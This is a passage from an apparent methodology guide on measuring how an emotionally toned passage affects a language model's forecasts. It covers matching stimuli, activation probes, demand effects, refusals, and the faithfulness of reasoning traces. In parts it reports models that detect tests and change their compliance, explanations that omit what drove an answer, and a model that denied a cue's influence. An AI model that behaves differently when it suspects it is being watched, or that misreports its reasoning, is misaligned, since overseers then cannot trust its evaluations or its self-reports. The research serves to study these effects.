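A language model can rate hundreds of passages cheaply, and the experimenter can compare its ratings with people's on a subset. The rating model should come from a different family than the model under test. If the tested model misreads an ironic passage as cheerful, it will probably do so both when rating the passage and when making its forecast, so a check based on its ratings won't reveal the error. The tested model's ratings are still worth collecting, because a disagreement with human readers may explain an odd result.

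### Testing for equivalence

A finding of "no significant difference" in arousal or length, which researchers often report, is weak evidence that their passages match. A test can miss a real difference when there are too few passages, so small or careless studies pass more easily.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The experimenter decides beforehand how large a difference would be tolerable, then calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the actual difference. If the whole interval lies within the tolerance, the passages count as matched. (This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level.) For *n* pairs, the interval is

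average difference ± *t* × *s*/√*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *t* comes from a standard table. With 12 pairs, *t* is 1.80. Here is an invented balance table for 12 mirrored pairs, with each difference calculated as gloomy minus cheerful:

| Feature | Average difference | 90% interval | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence (1–9) | −4.6 | −5.0 to −4.2 | Below −3 | Differs as intended |
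| Words | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | Within ±5 | Matched |
| Reading grade | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | Within ±0.5 | Matched |
| Certainty (1–9) | −0.4 | −0.7 to −0.1 | Within ±0.75 | Matched |
| Arousal (1–9) | 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.9 | Within ±0.75 | Not shown to match |

An ordinary significance test would lead to the opposite conclusions about the last two rows. The difference in certainty is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it is small and precisely measured, so it is tolerable. The difference in arousal is not significant (p = 0.15), but it varies so much between pairs that the true average difference could be as high as 0.9.

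The experimenter can find the pairs with the largest gaps in arousal, rewrite them and collect new ratings. Dropping those pairs and keeping the old ratings for the rest would make the remaining pairs look better matched than they are, because some of the gaps were probably chance errors by the raters. It also helps to check each pair separately. If one gloomy passage is 20 words too long and another is 20 words too short, the average difference is zero but neither pair matches.

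One way to choose the tolerance is to measure how much the feature affects the model's answers, for example by adding five bland words to several neutral passages and checking whether the library forecast changes. If even 20 extra words have no visible effect, a tolerance of five words is strict enough.

### Reading valence inside the model

Ratings show how people or another model respond to a passage, but the tested model may process it differently. If the tested model is open, researchers can look at its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes the passage.

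Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for directions in these numbers that correspond to valence and arousal. They took a large collection of texts labelled with 27 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average for neutral texts. They then asked the model to rate the valence and arousal of each emotion word and found the directions that best predicted the ratings. A new text gets its valence reading from

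reading = (*h* − *m*) · *w*

where *h* is the activation at the end of the text, *m* is the average activation, *w* is the valence direction and the dot multiplies the two lists of numbers item by item and adds up the results.

Llama 3.1-8B's valence readings for 44,728 single words correlated with human ratings at 0.71. Its arousal readings correlated at only 0.23, so they can't be used to confirm that two passages match in arousal. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to arousal's dependence on context, which single words lack. Arousal readings might therefore be more accurate for full passages, but that needs testing before anyone relies on them.

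The readings can still expose a problem. Sun and colleagues placed negative emotional sentences from an earlier study before a set of requests and measured the change. Every sentence lowered the valence reading, as intended, but every one also lowered the arousal reading. The largest shifts were −0.11 for valence and −0.07 for arousal. An experimenter who used these sentences as a purely "negative" condition would have changed both. (Researchers can also push activations along such directions to change a model's behaviour, which is a separate kind of experiment.)

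Anthropic found a similar structure in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Choi and Weber's summary, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had the model write short stories about characters with particular emotions and averaged its activations for each emotion. The main direction of variation correlated at 0.81 with ratings of valence, and the next correlated at 0.66 with arousal. The model also represented the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's. This could help an experimenter find out whether the model treats a gloomy first-person passage as a sad story or as a sign that the user is sad. Only the developer can take these measurements from a closed model. Outsiders testing one have to measure an open model instead, and its results then serve as one more set of ratings.

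The choice of layer to measure also matters. Venkatesh copied activations from emotional sentences into the model's processing of neutral ones, one layer at a time. The effect was largest between 14 and 27 percent of the way through the layers for negative sentences, and between 53 and 66 percent for positive ones. An experimenter who measures only one early layer could therefore detect the emotion in a negative passage but miss it in the matched positive one. These were small models reading single sentences, so the exact depths may not apply elsewhere, but checking several layers takes little extra work.

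Readings at two points in the prompt can help explain a null result. If the readings for the cheerful and gloomy versions differ at the end of the passage but not at the end of the library plan, the tone probably faded before the model began its answer. If they still differ at the end of the plan and the forecasts are the same, the model represented the tone but apparently didn't use it.

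## When the model recognises the experiment or declines to answer

Matching the passages doesn't help if the model recognises what the experiment is about and adjusts its answer to suit. It also doesn't help if the model declines to answer more often after one passage than after the other, because the remaining answers are no longer comparable.

Psychologists have long known that people adjust their behaviour in experiments. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, described an experimenter who asked acquaintances to do five push-ups. Those who had agreed to do a favour tended to ask "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically asked "Where?" In pilot studies, volunteers added up random digits for hours, even when a card told them to tear up each finished sheet. They later explained the task as a test of endurance or something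 similar.

Orne argued that volunteers want the study to succeed, so they look for its purpose and, largely without realising it, behave in ways that support the hypothesis. He called the clues they use demand characteristics. He suspected that these clues influence people most when they convey the purpose without making it obvious, because people who know exactly what the experimenter hopes to find may, in trying to be honest, behave in ways that go against it. A demand effect can therefore hide a real effect as well as imitate one.

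Clues about what an experiment is testing can produce results without any real treatment. Orne and a colleague left volunteers for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button, as in experiments on sensory deprivation. The researchers told the other group that they were control subjects and gave them no button. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, although only six of the differences were significant, even at a lenient 10 percent level.

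### Clues in a prompt

A model may recognise a particular study from its training data. As an early precaution against this, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) changed the details of three of the four classic experiments it studied. A model may also detect that it is being tested without identifying the test's purpose, or it may treat an emotional passage as a request to act out the emotion.

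A particular risk in this field is that the model acts out a mood. According to *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026), researchers commonly add statements such as "You are happy today" to the prompt. A model that gives a cheerful forecast after that sentence may just be following instructions. Questions about the model's mood "as if you were human", which appear in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), also encourage acting. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) uses a safer method, in which a model writes an imaginary story that never states the emotion directly and a separate model rates the story's valence and arousal.

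### What happens when the prompt names the study

Bose designed PsyAgentBench to find out how much an effect depends on the model recognising the experiment. Each experiment runs with a named prompt, which identifies the study, and a blind prompt, which presents the same task as routine work. Each experiment also runs with textbook content and invented content of the same structure.

One of the experiments is Solomon Asch's study of conformity. People say which of three lines matches a reference line, after several accomplices of the experimenter have all given the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group. In Bose's version, five scripted participants write the wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model replies, and the invented content replaces the lines with strings of symbols. For framing, the textbook content is the disease problem and the invented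 content is about fictional logistics failures. These are the results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B:

| Measure | Content | Blind | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity (share of trials in which the model gives the group's wrong answer) | Textbook | 0% | 83.3% |
| Conformity | Invented | 0% | 39.2% |
| Framing (extra safe choices under gain wording) | Textbook | 2 points | 62 points |
| Framing | Invented | 2 points | 79 points |

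An experimenter who used only the named prompt would have reported that the model was more than twice as conformist as people. With the blind prompt, the model never followed the group in 120 trials per version. Some replies in the named condition stated the correct line and then gave the group's answer instead, so the model could identify the right answer there too.

The effect was smaller for the disease problem than for the logistics failures. It should have been larger if the model had merely repeated the published framing result, so the model may have learned what framing experiments generally show and applied this to new content. New scenarios therefore offer little protection once a model recognises the type of experiment. The near-zero effects with blind prompts also call for some caution, because the model chose the safe option almost every time under both wordings, which could hide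 a modest effect. Large framing effects can also occur when the prompt doesn't name the study, as Chandramouli and Gernand found in six models.

Memory of the textbook task is a more likely explanation for Llama 3.3 70B's results. This model almost never conformed until Bose added a sentence describing it as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. With that sentence and a named prompt, it conformed in 46.2 percent of trials with lines but only 3.8 percent with symbols. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss-120B's conformity rate fell only from 96.7 percent with lines to 85.8 percent with symbols. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama models made errors in up to 10 percent of the symbol tasks even without a group, so the two versions differed in difficulty as well as familiarity.

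The added sentence also shows how a description can act as an instruction. In a test of whether gpt-oss-120B would return a favour, the agreeable description made it grant a costly request every time and a disagreeable one made it refuse almost every time, whether or not anyone had done it a favour. A passage that tells the model it is gloomy could outweigh the library plan in the same way.

PsyAgentBench gives strong evidence that naming a study can create an effect, but it can't show how common this is. Only the conformity experiment used more than one model. Each kind of content had a single scenario, and the analysis didn't account for similarities between answers to the same item. It is also unclear whether gpt-oss-120B recognised the studies, because the word "conformity" might have worked as an instruction to conform. Bose proposes testing this with wrong labels but has not yet done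 so.

### How often models notice a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Models are fairly good at this when asked directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and the rest from real use, and asked which were which. They measured the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models achieved between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

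Models mention the possibility of a test much less often when nobody asks. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted clues to a user's preferences in material such as emails and personal notes, which is the closest parallel to a context passage. In 11 of their 15 models, fewer than 5 percent of reasoning traces in any condition mentioned a test. The highest rate was 14.1 percent, in Kimi K2.6. Rates can be far higher elsewhere. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent over its training.

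Gema and colleagues removed the answers that mentioned a test, which were 2.7 percent of answers when the clue was in the user's message and 0.9 percent when it came from a software tool. This hardly changed their main comparison. Reporting results with and without such answers is still worthwhile, because a filter that removes more answers from one condition can itself create a difference between conditions.

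A trace that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activations of six open models, yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. The activations barely predicted which answers would mention a test. However, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such internal signals respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks, so they may reveal little about awareness. This is a good reason to present the library plan as ordinary prose, without numbered fields or answer codes.

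Models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) edited three open models to make them more or less suspicious. This changed how willing the models were to carry out requests, but the direction of the change differed between models. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, compliance also depended on the suspected purpose of the test: Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its boundaries. Both studies used safety tests, where suspicion is obviously relevant to the answer, so the effect on a building forecast may be smaller.

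### Refusals as missing data

In one PsyAgentBench experiment, gpt-oss-120B was asked to divide points between groups that differed only in something trivial, such as a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Psychologists use this task to measure favouritism. The model often declined, with refusal rates ranging from 0 to 23.8 percent across the 12 conditions. When it was given no personality description, naming the study raised refusals from 14.4 to 23.8 percent for the painting groups and lowered them from 19.4 to 10 percent for groups assigned by a coin toss. Refusals therefore filtered the answers behind each condition's favouritism score differently.

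Bose's software initially counted the refusals as formatting errors because they contained curly apostrophes and the program searched for straight ones. A refusal rule in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) made the opposite mistake. It flagged 121 answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but 118 of them engaged with the moral question and only declined to rate it on a numerical scale. The library experiment needs separate codes for a refusal, an assessment without a probability and a technical failure, and someone should read a sample of the responses under each code.

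Even a few refusals can remove a lot of data. In *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), Llama refused only 37 of 1,500 questionnaire items in its default condition, but this made five of the 15 personality profiles unusable because each profile needed nearly complete answers. The comparison runs had no refusals. Missing answers can also be concentrated in different conditions for different models, as they were for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026).

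Unequal refusals can create a valence effect even when tone doesn't change the model's forecasts. In an invented example, an experimenter collects 100 responses after each version of the choir story. Without refusals, 80 forecasts in each set would average 65 and the 20 more cautious ones would average 40, giving 60 overall. The model gives all 100 forecasts after the cheerful story. After the gloomy story, it replaces the 20 cautious forecasts with a statement that it can't responsibly give a number. The remaining 80 average 65, so the measured valence effect is +5 and the gloomy story appears to make the model more optimistic.

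Asking again until the model gives a number doesn't solve this, because the replacements may come from the optimistic group. A safer method is to calculate how far the missing answers could change the result. If a share *r* of answers is missing and the rest average *m*, then

lowest possible average = (1 − *r*) × *m* + *r* × lowest possible answer

highest possible average = (1 − *r*) × *m* + *r* × highest possible answer

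With 20 percent of the forecasts missing and a scale from 0 to 100, the average after the gloomy story lies between 52 and 72. Subtracting the cheerful average of 60 gives a valence effect between −8 and +12, so the effect could be in either direction. If the experimenter assumes that the missing forecasts would have been between 30 and 80, the range narrows to between −2 and +8. Random variation between repeats adds uncertainty.

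When effects are small, even a low refusal rate can make these bounds too wide to show the direction of the effect. For the choir averages of 61 and 58 used earlier, refusals of 3 percent in each condition would be enough. The refusal rate is also a result. In the invented example, the gloomy story didn't change the model's underlying forecast, but it made the model decline to give one 20 percent of the time.

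### Precautions for the library experiment

Besides using new stories and a new plan, the experimenter should avoid mentioning mood, bias or an experiment in the prompt. Placing the choir story and the plan in the same town newsletter would give them an ordinary reason to appear together. But this conflicts with the earlier precaution of saying that a program picked the story at random. The newsletter makes the story seem relevant to the town, while the random-choice notice makes the prompt look like a test. Running both versions would show whether the result depends on which one is used.

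The experimenter can then add labels, including a wrong one. Here are invented valence effects under three explanations:

| Label in the prompt | Model acts on the label | Any mention of a study matters | Tone works without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| "A study of how mood affects judgement" | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| "A study of how numbers affect estimates" | 0 | −8 | −8 |

A model that recognised the experiment without a label could also produce an effect of −8 in every row. To check for this, the experimenter can ask a closing question after the program has saved the forecast, so that the question can't influence it. Orne recommended starting with an open question such as "What do you think that the experiment is about?" and encouraging anyone who doesn't know to guess. In one of his hypnosis studies, the effect appeared only in subjects who could state the hypothesis.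 If the valence effect appears only in conversations where the model guesses that the study is about mood, a demand effect is a likely explanation.

The closing question may itself suggest that there was an experiment, and the model can also base its guess on the forecast it has just given. The answer also depends on the exact wording, so it is worth trying several versions. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks, it classed almost none as tests, but it classed about nine in ten as tests when they asked where the same transcripts came from.

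Orne dealt with the problem of hindsight by showing the procedure to people who had never taken part and asking them what it was for. With a model, the experimenter can give the passage and the plan in a new conversation and ask what result a researcher would expect, without asking for a forecast. If the model rarely answers that gloom should lower the forecast, a demand effect becomes less likely. If it usually gives that answer, the experimenter should make the purpose harder to spot and run the experiment again.

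## Measuring choices, stated beliefs and reasoning

In the library task, the experimenter asks the model for a probability, but could also ask for a decision or set a problem with a right answer. A passage can have a large effect on one of these outcomes and none on another.

| Outcome | Library version | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The inspector problem, whose answer is 86 percent | Whether tone causes errors | Rarely moves if the task is very easy or very hard |
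| Forced choice | "Should the town book the opening ceremony for the planned date?" | Whether tone changes a decision | Hides shifts too small to change the winning option |
| Option probabilities | The probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word | Shifts behind an unchanged choice | Many providers don't release them |
| Stated estimate | The forecast from 0 to 100 | What the model reports expecting | May not match what the model does |
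| Reasoning trace | The text before the answer | Which considerations the model wrote down | May leave out what mattered |

Option probabilities and stated estimates are easy to confuse. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent, it will answer yes in about 90 of 100 repeats, but it won't necessarily estimate the chance of an on-time opening at 90 percent.

Option probabilities are also less useful when the model reasons first. The overall chance of a "yes" is then

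P(yes) = Σ P(trace) × P(yes | trace), with the sum running over all possible traces.

Once a trace concludes in favour of booking, P(yes | trace) is close to 100 percent. The uncertainty is in which trace the model writes, so the experimenter must sample repeated traces to measure it.

### Choices that hide a shift

A ceiling effect occurs when a measure starts so close to its limit that it has little room to change. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, found a clear case in Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. They gave it the disease problem 500 times with gain wording and 500 times with loss wording. Jev chose the certain option every time under gain wording and 97 percent of the time under loss wording, so its choices alone suggested that framing had almost no effect.

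But loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by an average of 34 points. The starting point follows from Jev's confidence score, which for two options is

confidence = 2 × (probability of the likelier option) − 1

Confidence was about 90 percent under gain wording and between 16 and 25 percent under loss wording. The probability of the risky option therefore rose from roughly 5 percent to roughly 40 percent. Jev always returns the likelier option, so its choice changes only when the risky option passes 50 percent. A model that sampled from the same probabilities would have chosen the risky option about 5 times in 100 under gain wording and 40 times in 100 under loss wording.

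In an edited version of the problem, loss wording lowered the probability of the risky option by about 11 points, and all 1,000 choices were for the certain option. The 34-point increase therefore isn't a general measure of Jev's sensitivity to framing, and neither shift was visible in the choices.

Jev's sunk-cost results show the same problem at the other end of the scale. Asked whether to put more money into a poor project, Jev refused all 2,000 times. Yet money already spent raised the probability of investing from 1 percent to between 6 and 7 percent in the original version, and from 0 to about 9 percent in an edited one. In log-odds, a shift from 1 to 7 percent is fairly close to a shift from 5 to 40 percent (about 2.0 and 2.5), though it is much smaller in percentage points.

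A hidden shift in probability can have practical consequences even when the model's preferred answer stays the same. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model gives its answer a probability of at least 80 percent, and otherwise passes the request to a person. A fall from 83 to 77 percent would send the request to a person.

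Accuracy has similar limits. Of 30 problems that tested one rule of probability, Jev got 11 right every time and nine wrong every time. Placing a gloomy passage before those 20 problems might well leave accuracy unchanged, even if it shifted the model's probability of giving each answer. A short pilot without passages can identify the questions that get both right and wrong answers across repeated runs, where accuracy has the most room to change.

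### An investment experiment with irrelevant images

A model's choices can also change when its stated beliefs don't. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight OpenAI models choose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock paid out 75 percent of the time and a bad one 25 percent. The two types were equally likely, and the model didn't know which one it had. Each model played 100 blocks of six trials, with the same stock throughout a block, which gave 4,800 choices across the eight models.

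Each trial had four steps:

1. The model saw an image and described the past events or memories it brought to mind.
2. It chose the stock or the bond.
3. It learned what the stock had paid.
4. It stated the probability that the stock was good, and its confidence in that estimate.

Ten volunteers rated the valence of each of the 691 images, which ranged from marriage proposals to sports defeats. The instructions told the models that the images had no connection to the investment. Each block was a single conversation, so earlier images and answers remained in the context.

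The correct belief is known in this task. If the stock has paid $10 in *k* of *n* trials,

probability that the stock is good = 1/(1 + 3^(*n* − 2*k*))

For a belief *p*, the stock's average payoff is 10*p* − 5 dollars, which beats the bond only if *p* is above 0.8. After one good payout, the correct belief is 75 percent and the stock's average payoff is $2.50, so an investor who wants the highest average payoff should take the bond. If the second payout is also good, the correct belief rises to 90 percent and the stock's average payoff to $4.

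Zheng sorted the images into ten equal groups by valence. Moving up one group raised the choice of stock by 1.68 percentage points, and ten such steps give the headline figure of 16.8. (There are only nine steps from the lowest group to the highest, which gives 15.1.) Pleasant images raised the choice of stock by about five points compared with neutral pictures of things like chairs and lamps, and unpleasant ones lowered it by about six, so both tones contributed. Here are the main effects on the same ten-step scale:

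| Measure | Change over ten steps |
|---|---|
| Choice of stock, all eight models | +16.8 points |
| Choice of stock, five GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models | +24.4 points |
| Choice of stock, three GPT-5.4 models | +3.1 points |
| Stated probability, asked after the payout | +0.3 points |
| Stated probability, asked straight after the image and recall | +3.8 points |

The models' stated probabilities in the main experiment hardly responded to the images and stayed close to the Bayesian benchmark, averaging 49 percent against a correct average of 50. An experimenter who recorded only these beliefs would have concluded that the images were harmless, even though they changed the models' choices. With only the choices, the experimenter would probably have concluded that pleasant images made the models much more optimistic about the stock.

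Zheng proposes that images change how a model turns a belief into a choice. For the same stated belief, models bought the stock more often after pleasant images than after unpleasant ones. However, the models had stated that belief in the previous trial, before seeing the current image. The same pattern would appear if the belief itself rose after a pleasant image and went back down once the payout arrived.

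The reversed-order version gives this alternative some support, because beliefs changed when the question came straight after the image and recall. They changed far less than choices did, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a small rise in belief can change many choices if the model is close to its threshold for buying. It seems safe to conclude that the images affected choices, and that a belief question asked later missed some or all of their effect on beliefs.

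Even without images, the models bought the stock more often than their stated beliefs justified. The images can therefore explain only the part of this gap between belief and choice that changes with valence.

The library experiment should therefore include both the forecast and the question about the opening ceremony, asked in separate conversations.

### Recall as part of the treatment

The models' memories seem to have played an important role in their choices. Zheng used software to score how positive each recalled memory was. For the same image, the model was more likely to buy the stock in trials where it recalled a happier memory. Once the analysis controlled for the memory's tone, the image's valence no longer had a statistically significant effect. The link between memory and choice was clear for pleasant images but not significant for unpleasant ones.

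This fits the idea that images affect choices through the associations they evoke, but doesn't prove it. The experimenter chose the images at random, but the model wrote the memories, so something else, such as the earlier conversation, could have made both the memories happier and the choices bolder.

The request for memories was also part of the treatment. After seeing a picture of the basketball player LeBron James looking happy, one model wrote about championship celebrations and the pride of winning. That paragraph was still in the conversation when the model chose between the stock and the bond. The version without images also left out the recall question, so the experiment can't show the effect of the image alone. People who paste a picture or an email into a prompt rarely ask the model what memories it evokes, and the effect might be much smaller without that question.

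An experimenter can separate the two by running the cheerful and gloomy choir stories both with and without a request for recall. They can also test the role of memories directly by pairing the gloomy story with a recollection the model wrote after the cheerful one.

The images weren't mirrored pairs, so they could differ in arousal and content as well as valence. Some showed financial success, and one model linked an image of a man with a pile of money to Apple's share price. But sports images had an effect of 1.86 points per step, about the same as for the full set, so financial content can't fully explain the effect.

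Written cues also affected choices in a follow-up with GPT-4o-mini. Zheng trained the model further on positive or negative texts, then showed it a news item or restaurant review before each choice. Models trained on negative texts chose stock 20 points more often after a positive item than after a negative one, and the gap was 41 points for models trained on positive texts. Such one-sided training is unusual, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary models.

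### Running the model with and without reasoning

The GPT-5.4 models may have resisted the images because they reason better, as Zheng suggests. As with framing, switching reasoning on and off in one model is a cleaner test, and the quantity of interest is

effect of reasoning = valence effect with reasoning − valence effect without it

If the valence effect is −9 without reasoning and −3 with it, reasoning made the forecast less sensitive to the story, but the comparison doesn't show how. The model may have identified the story as irrelevant, or written so much about foundations and contractors that the story had less influence.

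Reasoning can also strengthen one kind of influence while weakening another. In the triage task of Blandfort and colleagues, reasoning reduced the influence of social-pressure cues, such as a user's stated preference, by an average of 65 percent, but more than tripled the influence of worked examples that favoured one group. In their reasoning traces, models often treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule of the task, which may explain the increase. Reasoning could likewise increase the influence of a gloomy story that looks like evidence about the town, even if it reduces the influence of tone alone.

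### Coding what the trace contains

Coding a trace means sorting it into categories that the experimenter has defined in advance. Blandfort and colleagues had a judge model place each trace in one of five categories according to how it treated the cue, and supply a quotation where the trace mentioned it. Their scheme adapts easily to the library experiment:

| Category | Invented example from a trace |
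|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the story | None |
| Mentions it without drawing a conclusion | "There is also an item about a choir." |
| Uses it as evidence | "The concert was badly run, so the town may struggle with this too." |
| Sets it aside | "The concert has no bearing on the building work." |
| Argues against its influence | "The story is gloomy, and I shouldn't let that affect the forecast." |

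Counting the risks and strengths that each trace lists for the library is also useful, because a gloomy story could make the model list more risks without mentioning the choir. The experimenter should first remove references to the story from the traces, so that the coder can't tell which version the model read.

Suppose traces list an average of 3.1 risks after the gloomy story and 2.4 after the cheerful one. If the stories are well matched and there are enough repeats, this is good evidence that tone changed the written reasoning, but it doesn't show that the extra risks lowered the forecast. Comparing forecasts between traces that list many risks and traces that list few wouldn't show that either, because a sentence early in the trace could have caused both the long list and the low forecast.

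The categories predict effects only loosely. Blandfort and colleagues found relatively large shifts in choice when the model went along with the cue in most of a comparison's traces. The median shift was zero when the model argued against the cue in most traces. It was also zero when most traces didn't mention the cue, but some shifts in that group were very large. Each comparison used only about eight answers per condition, so one changed answer moved the result by about 12.5 points, and chance probably explains some of the extreme shifts.

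### Whether traces reflect what drives the answer

A trace is called faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that written explanations can be unfaithful. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified their choices with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern.

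Models trained to reason mention what influenced their answers more often than other models do, but not often enough to rule out the influence of a factor they leave out. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

Tone is probably harder to detect in a trace than a hint. A hint names an answer, so a model that uses it has something definite to mention. A gloomy story may only make "delay" slightly more likely than "progress" in each sentence, and the trace may never refer to the story. A trace that cites the story as evidence is therefore more informative than one that doesn't mention it, though even a story the trace cites may have had little influence on the forecast.

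### Resampling from a chosen point

Resampling tests which parts of a trace affect the answer. The experimenter cuts a trace after a particular sentence, gives the model the prompt and the trace up to that point, and samples many new continuations. Repeating this at several points shows where the average forecast changes. Here is an invented trace written after the gloomy choir story:

| Trace up to and including | Average forecast over 50 continuations |
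|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 |
| "The builder has supplied a detailed schedule." | 60 |
| "Digging the foundations in winter is a serious risk." | 50 |
| "The budget includes a reserve." | 51 |

The forecast drops by ten points at the sentence about winter. To link this drop to the story's tone, the experimenter also has to check how often sentences like it appear after each story. If they appear in 40 percent of traces after the gloomy story and 15 percent after the cheerful one, and lower the forecast by ten points in both cases, they account for 0.25 × 10, or 2.5 points, of the valence effect.

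Deleting the sentence is a weaker test, because the model may bring up winter again later. If we write in a new sentence by hand, it might be one the model would never have produced. In 2025, Uzay Macar and colleagues found that such edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling until the model produced a sentence of the desired kind.

A swap can show whether tone acts through the trace at all. The experimenter takes complete traces written after each story, places them behind either story, and samples only the final forecast. Here are invented averages:

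| Source of the trace | Cheerful story in the prompt | Gloomy story in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Written after the cheerful story | 61 | 60 |
| Written after the gloomy story | 59 | 58 |

Changing the trace lowers the forecast by two points and changing the story lowers it by one, so most of the three-point valence effect passes through the written reasoning. Traces that mention the story need to be handled separately, because a complaint about a disastrous concert makes no sense after a story about a triumphant one. Macar and colleagues used a related method to study hints that changed the answer without appearing in the trace. The hints gradually influenced the reasoning, and this influence persisted after the researchers removed the hints from the prompt.

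Resampling and swapping both require access to the full trace and the ability to make the model continue from it. Open models allow this, but many commercial interfaces don't.

### Asking the model what influenced it

The easiest way to study influence is to ask the model about it. Blandfort and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, both run without reasoning. After each choice, they asked the model whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence its decision and, if so, whether it had worked. A judge model sorted the replies.

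They collected 5,200 replies from conditions in which a cue had made the model significantly less likely to choose the option it recommended. In 78 percent of the replies, the model correctly named the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. The model admitted an effect in 22 percent and almost never failed to notice the cue. The 78 percent figure almost entirely reflects GPT-5.2, which supplied 5,100 of the replies. DeepSeek supplied the other 100 and admitted an effect in 92 of them.

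Blandfort and colleagues describe this as an inconsistency between what the model states and what its choices reveal. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a cue that changes the overall rate of a choice doesn't change every answer. In one of their quoted examples, GPT-5.2 saves three people instead of two and explains that three is more, but it might well have done the same without the cue.

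The smallest possible share of false denials is

share of false denials ≥ size of the shift − share of answers that admit an effect

In the researchers' test of rewordings, the original statement of a user's preference for saving the old raised GPT-5.2's choice of the young from 57.2 to 69.9 percent, so at least 12 or 13 in 100 answers must have changed. Across all the triage backfires, GPT-5.2 admitted an effect in 16.5 percent of trials. If that rate applied here, the admissions could cover every changed answer, and every denial could be true. If the shift were 40 points and the admission rate stayed the same, at least 23 or 24 denials in every 100 trials would have to be false.

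A stricter test would use questions that the model always answers one way without the cue and the other way with it. If the model then denied that the cue had influenced its answer, it would almost certainly be wrong. The library forecast can't produce such clear cases, because a model that answers 58 after the gloomy story might have given the same number after the cheerful one.

### Which claims about reasoning the evidence supports

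These measures support different claims, and a study of tone and reasoning should state which one it is making:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support alone |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast changes with tone | Tone affects the answer | Tone affects the reasoning |
| The valence effect changes when reasoning is on | Reasoning alters sensitivity to tone | How it does so |
| Traces list more risks after gloomy passages | Tone affects the written reasoning | The extra risks lower the forecast |
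| A trace cites the passage as evidence | The passage entered the written argument | The answer would differ without it |
| A trace doesn't mention the passage | The written argument makes no explicit use of it | The passage had no effect |
| Continuations change after a sentence | That point in the trace affects the answer | Tone produced the sentence |
| The forecast follows the trace when the stories are swapped | Tone acts through the written reasoning | Which sentence carries the effect |
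| The model denies any influence | How the model describes its own answer | The passage had no effect |

An experimenter using a closed model can usually show that tone changes the forecast. If the provider releases the full trace, the experimenter can usually also show that tone changes the written reasoning. But they generally need an open model to show that the change in reasoning caused the change in the forecast.

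## Scoring open-ended answers

After a passage about a disastrous concert, a model may describe the library plan in gloomy words and still predict that the work will finish on time. The 0-to-100 forecast avoids this problem, but many real answers, such as reviews and recommendations, contain no number. The experimenter needs a way to score the text without mistaking wording picked up from the concert passage for a changed judgement.

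This means separating the tone of an assessment from its content, meaning the points it discusses, and from its conclusion. Here is an invented assessment written after the gloomy choir story:

> It is a grim time of year to start, and digging in the mud will be dreary. But the builder has a fixed contract and six weeks to spare. The extension should open on schedule.

Another follows the cheerful story:

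> This is a delightful plan with a splendid reading room and a cheerful team. But the steel comes in May and the opening is in April. The extension will almost certainly open after its planned date.

A simple sentiment score adds one for each pleasant word and subtracts one for each unpleasant word. The first assessment scores −2 ("grim", "dreary") and the second scores +3 ("delightful", "splendid", "cheerful"), which suggests that the gloomy story made the model more pessimistic. But the first assessment reaches the more optimistic conclusion. Each assessment also names a different risk.

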